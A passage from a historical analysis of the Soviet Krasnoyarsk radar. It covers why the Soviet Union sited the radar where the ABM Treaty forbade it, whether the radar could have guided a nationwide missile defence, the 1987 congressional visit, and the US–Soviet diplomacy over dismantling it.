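| No ability to work through deliberate interference | 2 to 3 years | No |
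| Signals typical of space-tracking radars | Not given | Not by photography, but a listening satellite could record them once the radar transmitted |
| No shelter against electromagnetic pulse, the burst of radio energy from a nuclear explosion | Would need a new radar | In part, during construction |
| No independent power supply | Would need a new radar | A separate power station, yes; generators inside a building, no |
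| No real-time data link for an early-warning system | Not given | Aerials, yes; buried cables, no |

Satellites could photograph the outside of the building in detail. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1985 that American photographic satellites could detect objects ten centimetres across and identify them if they were a little over a metre across. That was more than enough to measure an antenna. But most of Sidorov's features concerned electronics and software, which a sharper picture would not have revealed.

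Photographs gave some evidence about the power supply. The National Photographic Interpretation Center had seen a substation, cooling plants and storage tanks at Krasnoyarsk, and expected the support area to be about the same as that at Pechora, which was a working early-warning radar by 1988. Either Pechora had no independent power supply, in which case the lack of one at Krasnoyarsk did not rule out early warning, or the two sites differed in a way that could not be seen from above.

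A congressional group toured the site in September 1987, saw several floors of the receiver building and two of the transmitter, and took about 1,000 photographs. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reported that the group found no reinforced concrete walls to withstand a nuclear blast. This fits Sidorov's account of a radar without protection against nuclear effects, but it does not prove it, because builders can add a layer of metal later to shield against electromagnetic pulse.

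The visit did not show that the radar was for tracking satellites either. The group included Anthony Battista, an electronics expert on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Radar enigma*, he thought the radar's most likely purpose was early warning, though it would do this only with "marginal efficiency". Time's *Dueling Satellites* reported that the inspection had added little because the Americans already had such detailed satellite photographs.

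### The American reply

General William Burns, who led the American group in Geneva, asked questions rather than argue over each feature. He wanted to know whether the periods Sidorov had given ran one after another or at the same time, and how long it would take to finish the radar. Sidorov said three years, but a colleague, Vasil'yev, corrected him to three or four.

Burns's questions exposed the main weakness of the Soviet case. The radar was unfinished, and an unfinished early-warning radar would also have no warning computers or data links. If engineers could install them during construction, the two or three years for conversion would add little or nothing to the three or four already needed to finish the building. Sidorov's account was also inconsistent. He said that only building a new radar could fix the lack of shelter and independent power, but also that the existing one could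 become an early-warning radar in about three years. If it could, early warning did not depend on shelter or independent power.

Another Soviet expert, Kondrat'yev, argued that the treaty restricted only radars built for early warning. His argument ignored the cap in Agreed Statement F.

Sidorov proposed ways to make the limits last. The radar could use American computer components unable to process warning data in real time, and the two sides could agree on its signals. American scientists working at the space centre would see how it operated. Burns had set conditions that ruled out these proposals. Any solution had to restore the lead time that the treaty was meant to provide, remove all prohibited capability in a way the United States could verify, and add no new obligations such as on-site inspections. He thought only demolishing the radar down to its foundations would be enough. Burns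 told the head of the Soviet group, Viktor Karpov, that the presentation had covered only "the most uninteresting end" of the possible solutions.

His position was reasonable because satellites could show that a building was gone, but not that the computers inside a standing one were unchanged. The Soviet plan would have required foreign staff at the radar for as long as it stood. If the Soviets ever expelled them, most of the slow construction work would already be done.

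### How much the photographs proved

The outside evidence disproved Starodubov's story about manned flights. It also made early warning much more likely than satellite tracking to be the radar's main purpose, chiefly because the Soviets had taken a known warning design and pointed it at the gap in their warning coverage. But it could not rule out that they would also use the radar to track satellites, and they probably would have, as they did with their other warning radars. Reagan's 1987 report reflects this limit, calling the evidence "conclusive" only that the radar was "primarily designed" for detecting and tracking missiles. Agreed Statement F does not include the word "primarily", and the negotiators had left open how to treat a radar with two purposes.

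American officials also considered how the Soviets behaved. In January 1984 they called the radar "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later they dropped the qualification. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a presidential directive, cites evidence from 1984 but adds that continuing construction and the lack of a credible alternative explanation from the Soviets had strengthened the assessment. This inference was fair but limited. A government with a real space-tracking radar could have named the orbits it would watch and explained why the radar faced north-east. But the Soviet military was so secretive that its silence was weaker evidence than silence from a more open government would have been.

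Edward Ifft, an American arms control official, partly blamed the negotiators of 1972 for the trouble in *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1988). He wrote that their failure to define the difference between missile-defence and space-tracking radars had given the Soviets their "cover story". He wanted to accept a Soviet offer to work out criteria, and warned that the problem would otherwise recur. In 1984, the Federation of American Scientists had suggested that the two countries define "periphery" and "outward" numerically, and give notice before building any radar above the three-million cap. Rules like these could have allowed the two countries to settle most of the dispute with a photograph and a map.

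## Why did the Soviet Union build the radar where the treaty forbade it?

The Soviet government could have built the radar legally in the Arctic, but it chose the site near Krasnoyarsk, mainly because building there was cheaper. It overruled its own air-defence officers, who protested that the site broke the treaty. The fullest account comes from General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence and space-defence troops from 1967 to 1986 and lost the argument over the site. He published his memoirs in a Russian military history journal in 1993. *Зона ответственности* ("Area of Responsibility"; Поздеев, 2019) reprinted them for the centenary of Votintsev's birth.

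### The opening in the north-east

The 1972 plan that gave Soviet warning radars the extra job of tracking satellites was a design for a single early-warning system. Satellites and over-the-horizon radars, which bounce their signals off the upper atmosphere, would detect missiles as they took off. Large radars on Soviet territory would then detect the warheads as they approached. In April 1975 the government ordered the first two radars of the Pechora type, one at Pechora and one at Gabala in Azerbaijan, the site that American analysts called Lyaki.

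According to Podvig, a 1976–77 draft of the next stage would have saved money by adding only a new receiver at some older radar sites and only a new transmitter at others. The planners then decided to build complete radars, and in September 1979 the government approved a programme with five more of the Pechora type. Four would go up at existing radar sites in Kazakhstan, southern Siberia, Latvia and Ukraine. The fifth needed a new site, and the programme put it near Yeniseysk.

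By the Soviet dates, the decision on the radar came near the end of détente, three months after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on offensive weapons and three months before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. American analysts had supposed that the Soviets must have planned the radar earlier, at the height of détente, the Los Angeles Times reported in 1985.

The fifth radar was meant to cover the gap in the north-east, through which American submarines in the north Pacific could fire. Votintsev recalls that Soviet planners expected submarines with Trident missiles off the American west coast, and later ones with Trident II, which would bring the whole Soviet Union within range. The warning satellites of the time could detect launches only from the missile fields in the United States.

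### Norilsk, Yakutsk and Yeniseysk

According to Votintsev, a research institute of the air-defence forces modelled the problem and identified two possible sites, Norilsk and Yakutsk. Other accounts say the radar's designers proposed these sites, but Votintsev says the radio industry ministry, which was responsible for the design, had mentioned Yeniseysk in its own draft, and the air-defence command immediately rejected that site as a gross violation of the ABM Treaty.

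Yakutsk was soon ruled out because it didn't have enough electricity. It might not have satisfied the Americans anyway, because it is about 750 kilometres from the nearest coast, almost exactly as far as the Krasnoyarsk radar was from Mongolia, and a beam pointing north-east from there would have crossed more than 2,000 kilometres of Soviet land. Norilsk, a mining city north of the Arctic Circle, was the better legal choice. It is about 300 kilometres from the sea, and a beam from there would have crossed the Taymyr peninsula and gone out over the Arctic Ocean.

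The managers of the Norilsk mining combine promised to help with construction, but no railway connects Norilsk with the rest of the country. Builders would have had to bring in materials and a large amount of equipment by a roundabout sea route, at greater cost. Another officer in Pozdeev's collection puts the electronics of a Pechora-type radar at more than 300,000 separate units, compared with about 25,000 for the older Hen House type. Yeniseysk, by contrast, was close to a railway and to the power supply of industrial Siberia.

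Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, took up the question several times. He rejected Norilsk and insisted on Yeniseysk, and the deputy defence minister in charge of construction supported him. The decision astonished Votintsev, who thought highly of Ogarkov. The air-defence officers kept objecting. Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister, finally told a large meeting that anyone in the air-defence forces who spoke against Yeniseysk again would lose his post.

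Votintsev gives no dates for these meetings. Ogarkov became chief of the General Staff in January 1977, so the main argument probably took place between then and the government's decision in September 1979.

A memoirist who was overruled has an interest in showing that he was right, but two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, give much the same account in *The Big Five*, their 1995 book on how Moscow made its arms control decisions. They too say that Ustinov and the General Staff settled the matter, and they write that "the economic rationale proved the determining factor in making this choice". The American arms control writer Michael Krepon quotes them in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019).

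The General Staff prevailed over one of the armed services here, which was unusual. Hines (1995) interviewed former Soviet officials for *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* and found that the arms industry, and even the separate services, generally had more say than the General Staff over which weapons the country built. Ustinov's support probably made the difference in this case. He was an industry man himself and had overseen arms production for the Communist Party before he became minister in 1976.

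### Satellite-detection site number three

General Staff officers answered the objection that the radar would violate the treaty by arguing that it could count as a site for detecting satellites. The station received the designation OS-3, from the Russian words for satellite detection.

The designation alone is weak evidence of bad faith. OS-1, at Mishelevka, and OS-2, at Balkhash, began as real space-surveillance sites and later acquired early-warning radars, so a Soviet officer could regard an OS station as a site for both jobs.

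The order of events is stronger evidence against the satellite-tracking explanation. The planners started from a gap in the early-warning network and looked at sites nearer the edge of the country, including Norilsk and Yakutsk. They would not have needed to study those sites for a satellite-tracking radar, which they could have put anywhere. They began calling it a satellite-tracking radar only after they had settled on a place where the treaty prohibited an early-warning radar. So the planners, at least in the Defence Ministry, knew of the problem and chose the label to get round it.

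It is harder to establish what the planners expected to happen next. Savel'yev and Detinov write that "no one, of course, could have imagined" the political trouble that followed, but Votintsev remembered officers who objected until the minister threatened them. These accounts could both be true if the officers objected on legal grounds and nobody thought hard about the consequences of breaking the treaty. Until then the two governments had dealt with their complaints about the treaty privately, in the Standing Consultative Commission, and the planners may have expected another quiet exchange there.

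The Defence Ministry seems to have expected the Americans to see the radar and to have relied on having an explanation ready. Votintsev, a senior Soviet commander, writes that American satellites recorded the progress of the work almost daily. He was wrong about the early years, since the Americans first photographed the site in July 1983, but his remark suggests that he took satellite surveillance for granted. The builders also made no visible effort to camouflage the radar.

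### The CIA study and the Katayev note

In 1986 an American and a Soviet official document, both secret, described the radar's purpose in the same way.

The American version was a fourteen-page CIA study of the radar as closing the last gap in Soviet early warning. Hoffman (2010) reports in *The Glasnost tours* that the CIA's analysts also attributed the location to nearby transport and the wish to save money. They reached this conclusion years before Votintsev or Savel'yev and Detinov published anything, so neither the Russian memoirs nor the American version is simply the source of the other.

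The CIA did not release the study until 2000. About a year after the agency had worked out why the Soviets built the radar there, the Los Angeles Times wrote in a 1987 editorial that "nobody in this country knows why." Publishing the study would not have hurt the legal case against Moscow, but it would have made the more alarming explanations harder to defend.

The Soviet document is a note of 24 December 1986 by Vitaly Katayev, the deputy head of the Communist Party Central Committee's defence department. Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, had attacked Soviet military programmes in a speech the month before, and Katayev reviewed the charges for his superiors. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, published extracts in translation. Katayev conceded that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b), because its antenna faced into Soviet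 territory to cover the north-eastern direction of missile attack. He added that Soviet officials had repeatedly told the Americans the radar was for monitoring space.

Katayev wrote the note for colleagues while his government was still denying the violation, and he had no reason to invent one. The note is therefore better evidence of the radar's purpose than anything written after the official admission in 1989. It does not explain the choice of site, and it cannot establish what the planners knew in 1979 because it records only what a party official knew in 1986.

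### Were six minutes worth having?

According to the secret report that Gertz obtained, building the radar inland rather than on the north-eastern border reduced missile warning time by six minutes. That was a large loss, since a submarine-launched missile might arrive in less than half an hour, and it was evidence that the radar was not meant for early warning.

That comparison is with a border site, but Votintsev's account mentions no plan for one. The real alternatives were Norilsk and Yakutsk. A missile fired from a submarine in the Gulf of Alaska at a target 7,400 kilometres away, about the range of Trident I, would fly for around 27 minutes and reach an altitude of about 1,200 kilometres. Each radar could first detect the warhead when it cleared the horizon, and the horizon formula used earlier for satellites gives the approximate time.

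| Radar site | Distance from the submarine | Missile warning time gained over Krasnoyarsk |
|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk | 6,900 km | None |
| Norilsk | 6,100 km | About 3 minutes |
| Yakutsk | 5,100 km | About 5 minutes |

These figures depend on the submarine's position and the missile's target, and they assume that the warhead flies roughly towards the radar. But they suggest that by turning down Norilsk, the General Staff gave up about half as much warning time as the American argument implied. Three minutes is still a real loss for a system meant to let leaders respond before the warheads land, but a defence ministry trying to save money could have accepted it.

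Podvig goes further and doubts that the gap was ever a serious danger. The only American missiles that could use it were the Trident I missiles on submarines in the Pacific. These were not accurate enough to destroy protected targets such as missile silos, so they would have been of little use in a surprise attack meant to disarm the Soviet Union. Podvig also argues that Soviet decision-makers in practice wanted to be sure of detecting an attack large enough to threaten their ability to retaliate, and never insisted on seeing every possible launch.

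The planners of 1979 could not be so relaxed, because they also expected Trident II, which was accurate enough to threaten silos. Still, what the government did next fits Podvig's view better than Votintsev's, because a government that feared an attack from the Pacific would have moved faster. The month it approved the radar, it also ordered a new generation of satellites able to detect launches from the oceans. The ones watching the Pacific would have needed a new control station in the Soviet Far East. That station had low priority and was reportedly finished only in 1998, and by 2002 Russia had still not put a satellite in any of the three positions set aside for the Pacific. The radar gap stayed open until the 2010s.

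If the gap in radar coverage mattered so little, then a second-rate site was good enough, and the Soviet government broke an important treaty for a radar it could have done without.

### Economy and its rivals

There is good evidence that the Soviet Union chose the site mainly to save money. Votintsev, who opposed the decision, describes it as a choice about cost and transport. So do Savel'yev and Detinov, who studied it from the arms control side, and the CIA, which studied it from outside. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, gave the same explanation when he privately told his American counterpart about the radar in September 1989, though it was also the least embarrassing explanation for him to give. None of these accounts includes a figure for the saving.

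Building one radar inland may also have saved the Soviets the cost of a second station. A radar far back from the coast covers a wider stretch of it within the same 110-degree sector, though it detects incoming warheads later. The Los Angeles Times wrote in its 1987 editorial that two smaller radars elsewhere could have done the job legally.

After the ABM Treaty ended in 2002, Russia was free to build early-warning radars in its interior. When it finally filled the north-eastern gap, it again chose a site outside Yeniseysk, where the new radar went on combat duty in December 2017. The newer type is much quicker to build, so the costs are not strictly comparable, but the location evidently had practical advantages unrelated to the military plans of the 1970s.

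Some American officials suspected a more ambitious plan. The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986) reported a debate inside the Reagan administration, in which the CIA leaned towards the view that the radar was for early warning, while the Defense Department stressed that it might be an early step towards a nationwide missile defence. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, called such radars "the foundation for any system of territorial defense". The suspicion had some basis, since Soviet engineers had worked on a nationwide defence in the 1960s, and in 1968 Votintsev chaired a commission that reviewed a design for one, called Avrora.

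But the way the site was chosen makes this motive unlikely. If the radar had been meant to direct interceptors over the interior, planners would have wanted it there from the start, not at Norilsk. It also counts against the motive that Votintsev, who commanded the troops who would have operated a nationwide defence, fought the site that supposedly served one. In a secret memorandum of November 1987, published by George Washington University, the ministers responsible for arms control discussed what they might get in return for giving up the radar. They also dismissed as untrue the American charge that the Soviet Union was laying the groundwork for a nationwide defence. They had little reason to mislead their own leadership on this, although they could still have been repeating a convenient official position. Whether the radar could have guided interceptors, regardless of intent, is a separate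 technical question.

Another theory is that Moscow built the radar to test whether Washington would tolerate a violation, but no known Soviet account describes such a plan. Hines found that internal pressures mostly drove Soviet decisions about nuclear forces, and that American behaviour influenced them much less than American analysts believed. The theory is also hard to reconcile with the OS-3 label, which the General Staff adopted to avoid a confrontation. In the theory's favour, Ustinov and Ogarkov were willing to risk an American protest, but they were indifferent to the reaction rather than trying to provoke one.

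The air-defence command knew the treaty and cited it in its objection, and the General Staff had a reply prepared. Poor coordination still explains part of what happened, because the Soviet system handled that objection badly. Votintsev's account includes the air-defence command, the General Staff, the military construction chief and the radio industry, but nobody from the Foreign Ministry, whose diplomats would later have to defend the radar. The people who stood to save money on construction made the decision, and after Ustinov's threat no officer could safely ask them to reconsider it.

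## Could the radar have guided a nationwide missile defence?

The Soviet Union built the Krasnoyarsk radar for early warning, but such a radar can help a missile defence whatever its builders intend. It could not have steered interceptors to their targets by itself, but it could have helped direct smaller radars towards incoming warheads if it survived the opening minutes of a nuclear attack. Nearly everyone in Washington agreed that the radar broke the treaty, but officials and analysts argued for years about how useful this ability would be.

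### What a large radar adds

By the early 1980s Soviet engineers were developing missile-defence equipment that crews could set up at a new site in months, including interceptors, launchers and a transportable radar that the Americans called Flat Twin. A small radar like this detects warheads late and has to search for them before it can track them. A large radar can detect them much farther away, calculate their paths and send the results ahead, so that the small one only has to watch the right part of the sky. Lawrence Gershwin, a CIA specialist on strategic weapons, described this role to Congress in June 1985. According to The New York Times, he added that it did not necessarily mean the Soviets intended to build a nationwide defence.

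The American agencies disagreed about how much Flat Twin needed help from a large radar. In the 1982 estimate by the Director of Central Intelligence, the CIA judged that a single Flat Twin alone would have almost no practical ability to stop long-range missile warheads, while the Defense Intelligence Agency and Army intelligence thought it could defend a useful sector. The agencies agreed that with tracks from a large radar, the new equipment could intercept nearly every type of American warhead then in service, at least if the warheads came one at a time and without decoys.

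### The case for alarm

Richard Perle and the Defense Department treated the Krasnoyarsk radar as a "long lead time element" of a possible national defence. The Pentagon set out the argument in 1986 in "Strategic Defense and Space Operations", a chapter of *Soviet Military Power*, its annual booklet on Soviet forces. It argued that the large radars took years to build and the new sites would take months, and that the two together suggested Moscow might be preparing to defend its whole territory. In the same chapter, it described the Krasnoyarsk radar as designed to detect and track missiles, including for early warning. The Pentagon's public case was therefore more about what the whole network could become than about this one radar.

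Twenty senators, including Bob Dole, John McCain and several Democrats, went further in a 1988 letter to Reagan, which Powell attached to his memorandum. They wrote that the radar would have about ten times the power of each radar planned for Safeguard, the American missile defence of 1969. They added that it stood near many important missile bases and that its location reduced missile warning time by six minutes. They argued that all this strongly suggested battle management. Robert Jastrow had drawn the same conclusion in 1985 from the nearby missile field, telling Gertz that the radar's function was "unmistakable".

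High power is weak evidence of a missile-defence role, because an early-warning radar needs it too. The radar's closeness to missile fields is a better argument, but the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that few places in the Soviet Union are far from some strategic target. The five fields it named, which others had cited, lay roughly 200 to 1,250 kilometres from the radar, all to the south or west, behind the antenna. The radar could have tracked warheads flying towards these fields from the north-east, but only until they passed overhead, shortly before interceptors had to hit them.

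The American system used two kinds of radar. One stood near the northern border and detected warheads as early as possible. The other stood close to the missiles it defended and guided the interceptors, and in the Safeguard design it had four faces to cover every direction. The Federation of American Scientists argued that Krasnoyarsk was too far inland for early detection and too far from the missile fields to guide interceptors. The radar had only one face, so it could not detect missiles fired from submarines in the Indian Ocean. The group was wrong, however, to think that it also faced the wrong way for American land-based missiles. A missile from Wyoming would have approached from about 13 degrees east of north, well inside the radar's sector.

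### Gates's answers to Proxmire

Robert Gates, who then ran the CIA's analysis, made the doubts public in written answers to Senator William Proxmire, which The New York Times reported in January 1986. Radars of this type, he wrote, were "large fixed installations, vulnerable to direct attack", and nuclear explosions might black them out. He questioned whether a defence that depended on a few such sites would be worth having. Gates said only that some analysts thought the radar less suitable for battle management than others did, not that it was useless. He added that the CIA was still worried about the Soviet potential to deploy a widespread defence.

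His answers reflected an argument the agencies had been having in secret since before they found the radar. In 1982 the CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau had listed the weaknesses of the large radars on the Soviet periphery. The radars stood in exposed places, used low frequencies, and faced only outward, so missiles could hit them from behind. Krasnoyarsk's inland position removed only the first weakness.

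### Why long waves are a handicap

A radar's wavelength affects how precisely it can locate a target. The width of its beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At Krasnoyarsk, two-metre waves and an 80-metre receiving face give a beam width of 0.025 radians, or about 1.4 degrees. At a distance of 2,000 kilometres, the beam is 50 kilometres wide. A radar using ten-centimetre waves can produce a beam a fifth as wide with a face only 20 metres across. If the echo is strong, engineers can place a target within a small part of the beam, but a narrower beam still locates it more precisely.

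Short waves also help in measuring distance and telling objects apart. A radar can usually spread its signal over only a few per cent of its operating frequency, so shorter waves, which have a higher frequency, allow a wider spread in hertz. A wider spread lets the radar separate objects that are closer together. With a spread of 2 per cent, the two-metre radar can separate objects about 50 metres apart along the beam, and the ten-centimetre radar objects 2.5 metres apart. The missile-defence radars around Moscow used shorter waves than Krasnoyarsk, which made them better at the precise tracking needed to guide an interceptor. A rougher position would be enough for passing tracks to another radar, because searching a small patch of sky is far easier than searching all of it.

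Blackout was a more serious problem. Radiation from a nuclear explosion high above the ground knocks electrons loose from the atoms of the air. A passing radio wave shakes these electrons, which bump into air molecules and turn the wave's energy into heat. A longer wave pushes each electron in one direction for longer before reversing, so the electron picks up more speed and loses more energy when it collides. At the heights where most of this happens, the loss in decibels grows with the square of the wavelength:

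loss ∝ *λ*².

A two-metre wave therefore loses 400 times as many decibels as a ten-centimetre wave. If a patch of air lets through only a ten-thousandth of the longer wave's energy (a loss of 40 decibels), the shorter wave loses 0.1 decibels, or about 2 per cent of its energy. The free electrons also bend radio waves, which makes a target appear in the wrong place, and the bending also grows with the square of the wavelength.

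In July 1962, an American test called Starfish set off a 1.4-megaton explosion about 400 kilometres up, which lit the sky over Honolulu, nearly 800 miles away. The physicist Theodore Postol (2022) writes in *Route to Armageddon* that after such an explosion, an early-warning radar like the American one on Cape Cod could not search the sky behind the explosion for tens of minutes. The Cape Cod radar uses waves of about 70 centimetres, so Krasnoyarsk's two-metre waves would lose roughly eight times as many decibels. A missile from a submarine in the Pacific would arrive in less than half an hour, so one explosion at the right moment could have prevented the Krasnoyarsk radar from detecting much of an attack.

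The Defense Intelligence Agency and Army intelligence answered that explosions disturb every radar, and that blinding the whole Soviet network would be a major operation. They also noted that explosions over the interior would not affect radars on the periphery, but this did not apply to Krasnoyarsk, whose beam crossed thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. The long-range Soviet interceptors carried nuclear warheads and worked above the atmosphere. If the Soviets had used them to defend eastern Siberia, their own explosions could have blinded the radar directing the defence.

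### How long would it have to last?

A vulnerable radar may still be useful if it works for long enough. The 1982 estimate was that destroying all the supporting radars with high confidence would take perhaps several hundred warheads, though an attacker content to open a few corridors through the defence would need far fewer. The United States had some 5,000 warheads on submarines alone, so it could have spared several hundred in a full-scale attack. Sparing them would have been harder after a Soviet first strike had destroyed many American weapons and disrupted communications. An article in The Christian Science Monitor in September 1987 argued on these grounds that even a marginal radar might be good enough against a ragged counterattack.

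Two years earlier, in The Christian Science Monitor, Michael Lewis had suggested a more defensive use for the radar. The Soviets kept about 75 per cent of their warheads on land-based missiles, and the new American Trident II could threaten most of these. Lewis thought the radar might survive long enough to help save a significant number of missiles, though it could not protect cities. Missile silos are easier to defend because only enough missiles to retaliate need to survive, whereas a single warhead can destroy a city. The radar was therefore more plausible as part of a limited defence of missile fields than as part of a nationwide defence, but either would have needed interceptors that the Soviets had not deployed in Siberia.

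### The visit of September 1987

The Soviet government let nine Americans look inside the Krasnoyarsk radar in early September 1987. Hoffman credits the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov with getting permission, seven months after the Communist Party leadership had refused to let him show Americans a secret laser site. Three of the visitors were Democratic members of the House of Representatives, Thomas Downey of New York, Bob Carr of Michigan and Jim Moody of Wisconsin. The other six were four congressional staff members, including Anthony Battista, and two scientists, the seismologist Charles Archambeau and the nuclear physicist Thomas Cochran.

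They spent about four hours at the site. The Los Angeles Times reported that they brought back more than two hours of videotape and samples of concrete, as well as the thousand photographs. They judged the radar to be at least two years from completion, badly built, and unlikely ever to serve in a missile defence. Downey said the building would have been condemned in the United States. The group also concluded that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time", because it was unfinished.

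Moody gave his reasons in *A visit to Krasnoyarsk*, published in The Christian Science Monitor that October. He had seen no hardening against nuclear blast and no sign of an independent power supply, and he thought the frequency was wrong for battle management. In his view, the location best suited early warning, and the radar might become a "technical violation" once it was working but posed no military threat to the United States.

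The missing protection was the most useful of these findings, because a battle-management radar has to keep working while warheads explode around it, whereas an early-warning radar has done its main job once it reports an attack. If the other Pechora-type radars were built the same way, the finding also weakened the Defense Intelligence Agency's argument that the network could direct a nationwide defence. The poor concrete was much weaker evidence, because Soviet industry often produced crude equipment that worked.

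Charles Redman, the State Department spokesman, said the group's findings did not change the administration's conclusion that the radar was a violation, which only dismantling it could resolve. He called the visit "a small but welcome step" towards openness, but warned against relying on a single tour when Moscow was seeking publicity before a meeting of foreign ministers. A Los Angeles Times editorial agreed that the tour had added little. It said Americans already knew that the radar was underpowered and easy to blind, which is hard to reconcile with the senators' claim that it was very powerful.

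### Violation, significance and intent

The two sides often answered different questions. The radar could have violated the treaty even if it had little military value, and military value alone would not have proved that the Soviet Union was planning a breakout.

| Source | Did it break the treaty? | Did it matter militarily? | Was it a step towards breakout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Military Power, 1986 | Yes | Yes, together with other programmes | Possibly |
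| Twenty senators, 1988 | Yes | Yes | Probably meant for battle management |
| CIA officials (Gershwin in 1985, Gates in 1986) | Yes | Analysts disagreed, according to Gates | Not necessarily, according to Gershwin |
| Moody, 1987 | Perhaps, once in operation | No | Very unlikely |
| Federation of American Scientists, 1984 | Perhaps not, if it was for anti-satellite weapons | Very little | Implausible |

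The visitors' findings helped the Soviet Union's case on the violation less than the headlines suggested. Article VI(b) applies to early-warning radars whether or not they are well built, hardened or useful in a war, so Moody's conclusion that the radar was probably for early warning supported the American charge. Vitaly Katayev had conceded the same point nine months earlier in the internal note that George Washington University published.

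The radar's military significance depended on how much time it would save the Soviets in building a nationwide defence, and the Pentagon's argument on this point was weaker than it sounded. In 1982 the agencies estimated how soon the Soviets could complete a defence with 2,000 launchers if they began that year. The estimate was 1993 if they needed a new network of large radars in the interior, and between 1990 and 1992 if existing radars and those under construction were enough. In the latter case, the completion date depended on how quickly they could build launch sites and small radars. A new network of large radars would therefore have added one to three years.

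The CIA and the State Department's analysts thought a nationwide defence needed four or five new radars. Crews could build these at the same time, so finishing one early would not bring the defence forward, because it would still have to wait for the last. Krasnoyarsk also did not meet the analysts' specification, since it faced one way and used long waves. Krasnoyarsk mattered more if the Defense Intelligence Agency was right that the outer radars were good enough to guide the defence, because it then filled the last gap in a network that was nearly ready.

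The administration did not act as if the threat was urgent. Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Los Angeles Times in March 1985 that American security "has not yet suffered" from Soviet violations. The Pentagon had not asked for extra money for countermeasures such as decoys. As late as 1988, Powell's staff wrote that the government had no specific military response it wished to make.

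Evidence of a planned breakout would have included more interior radars and large numbers of interceptors and small radars. In August 1987 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency drafted answers to Senator Jesse Helms, who had asserted that all nine Pechora-type radars were for battle management. In the draft, which Staples (1987) circulated in *Response to Senator Helms' Soviet ABM Compliance Questions*, the agency stated that the US government had made no such finding. It reported no evidence that the Soviets were mass-producing the Flat Twin radar or deploying it in secret, and it expected a nationwide defence to require extensive further construction.

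By then the intelligence agencies had become less worried about a breakout. The CIA's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1986) put the chance of a widespread deployment beginning in the 1980s at about 10 per cent, down from 10 to 30 per cent before the agencies found the radar. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought this might be too low. The agencies lowered their estimate because a breakout could unite the United States and its allies behind Reagan's own missile-defence programme, not because of the radar itself.

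In 1985 an administration arms control specialist gave the Los Angeles Times a more modest explanation, that the treaty had "low priority to the Russians". This fits what Votintsev later wrote about the choice of site. Such an attitude was still a reason for concern, because a government willing to break the treaty to save on construction might also break it for a larger gain.

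## How did Moscow move from denial to admission and demolition?

For four years after the first American protest, in 1983, the Soviet government kept denying the violation. The Reagan administration meanwhile called the radar "almost certainly" a violation in January 1984, dropped the qualification a year later, and demanded that the Soviets dismantle it. In the letter that Powell forwarded to Reagan in 1988, twenty senators reminded him that the House of Representatives had voted unanimously, and the Senate overwhelmingly, to support his finding the year before. With Congress behind the finding, Moscow had little to gain by waiting for a more sympathetic president.

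### A halt in construction, and its price

During 1987 Soviet officials began to look for a trade. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov suggested to Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, that the two governments accept the radar. In return Moscow would accept two American radars that it called violations, at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. According to a *Memorandum of Conversation* in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*, Nitze replied that the limits on radars were meant to give warning of a breakout, and that waiting until the Krasnoyarsk radar was operating would defeat their purpose.

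On 23 October 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told Secretary of State George Shultz that work on the radar would stop for a year. In Hoffman's account, Shultz replied that the United States would accept nothing short of dismantling. Work does seem to have stopped. The following summer Powell told Reagan that, according to the CIA, nobody was doing serious work at the site or had even repaired the damage from the previous year's weather.

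Four weeks after Gorbachev's announcement, six senior officials, including foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze, defence minister Dmitri Yazov and KGB head Viktor Chebrikov, set out what Moscow might get in return for further concessions. In their memorandum, the National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, they suggested extending the halt if the Americans stopped work at Fylingdales and agreed to talks about their own radars. The Soviet Union would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk only "as a measure of last resort", and only if both countries gave up for ten years their right to leave the ABM Treaty.

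The ten-year pledge was a lot to ask. Moscow valued the treaty largely as an obstacle to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the programme to develop a large American missile defence that Reagan had announced in March 1983. The pledge would have kept the United States from deploying such a defence until the late 1990s. The six officials were treating an illegal radar as a bargaining chip, which Washington would not accept. Edward Ifft told a Soviet colleague in September 1988 that the United States could not appear to give anything in return for correcting a violation.

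### The argument over a material breach

According to an *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States, the administration decided for the Moscow summit of May 1988 to tell the Soviets that it would sign no strategic arms agreement until the radar issue was resolved. This threatened the START negotiations to cut long-range nuclear weapons by about half, which Gorbachev wanted to succeed. The ABM Treaty required a review every five years, and the third was due by 2 October. The twenty senators urged Reagan to use that review to declare a material breach.

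The term "material breach" comes from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which defines it as violating a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". Powell's staff added a comment from the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the convention, that the breach must be serious but the provision need not be one of the treaty's fundamental ones. All the agencies agreed that the ban on such radars was essential, but they disagreed about whether an unfinished radar was a serious enough breach of it.

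*Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, in Foreign Relations of the United States, records that Reagan's advisers argued in front of him for 43 minutes on 6 July 1988 about whether the radar was already a material breach. General Robert Herres, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it could not be one until it began operating, because nobody would know its characteristics before then. For the moment it was a structure that "someday could house a radar". Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, agreed. Most of the others answered that the work already done had used up lead time. Edwin Meese, the attorney general, compared the Soviets to a burglar who has committed a crime even if he climbs in through a window and back out again.

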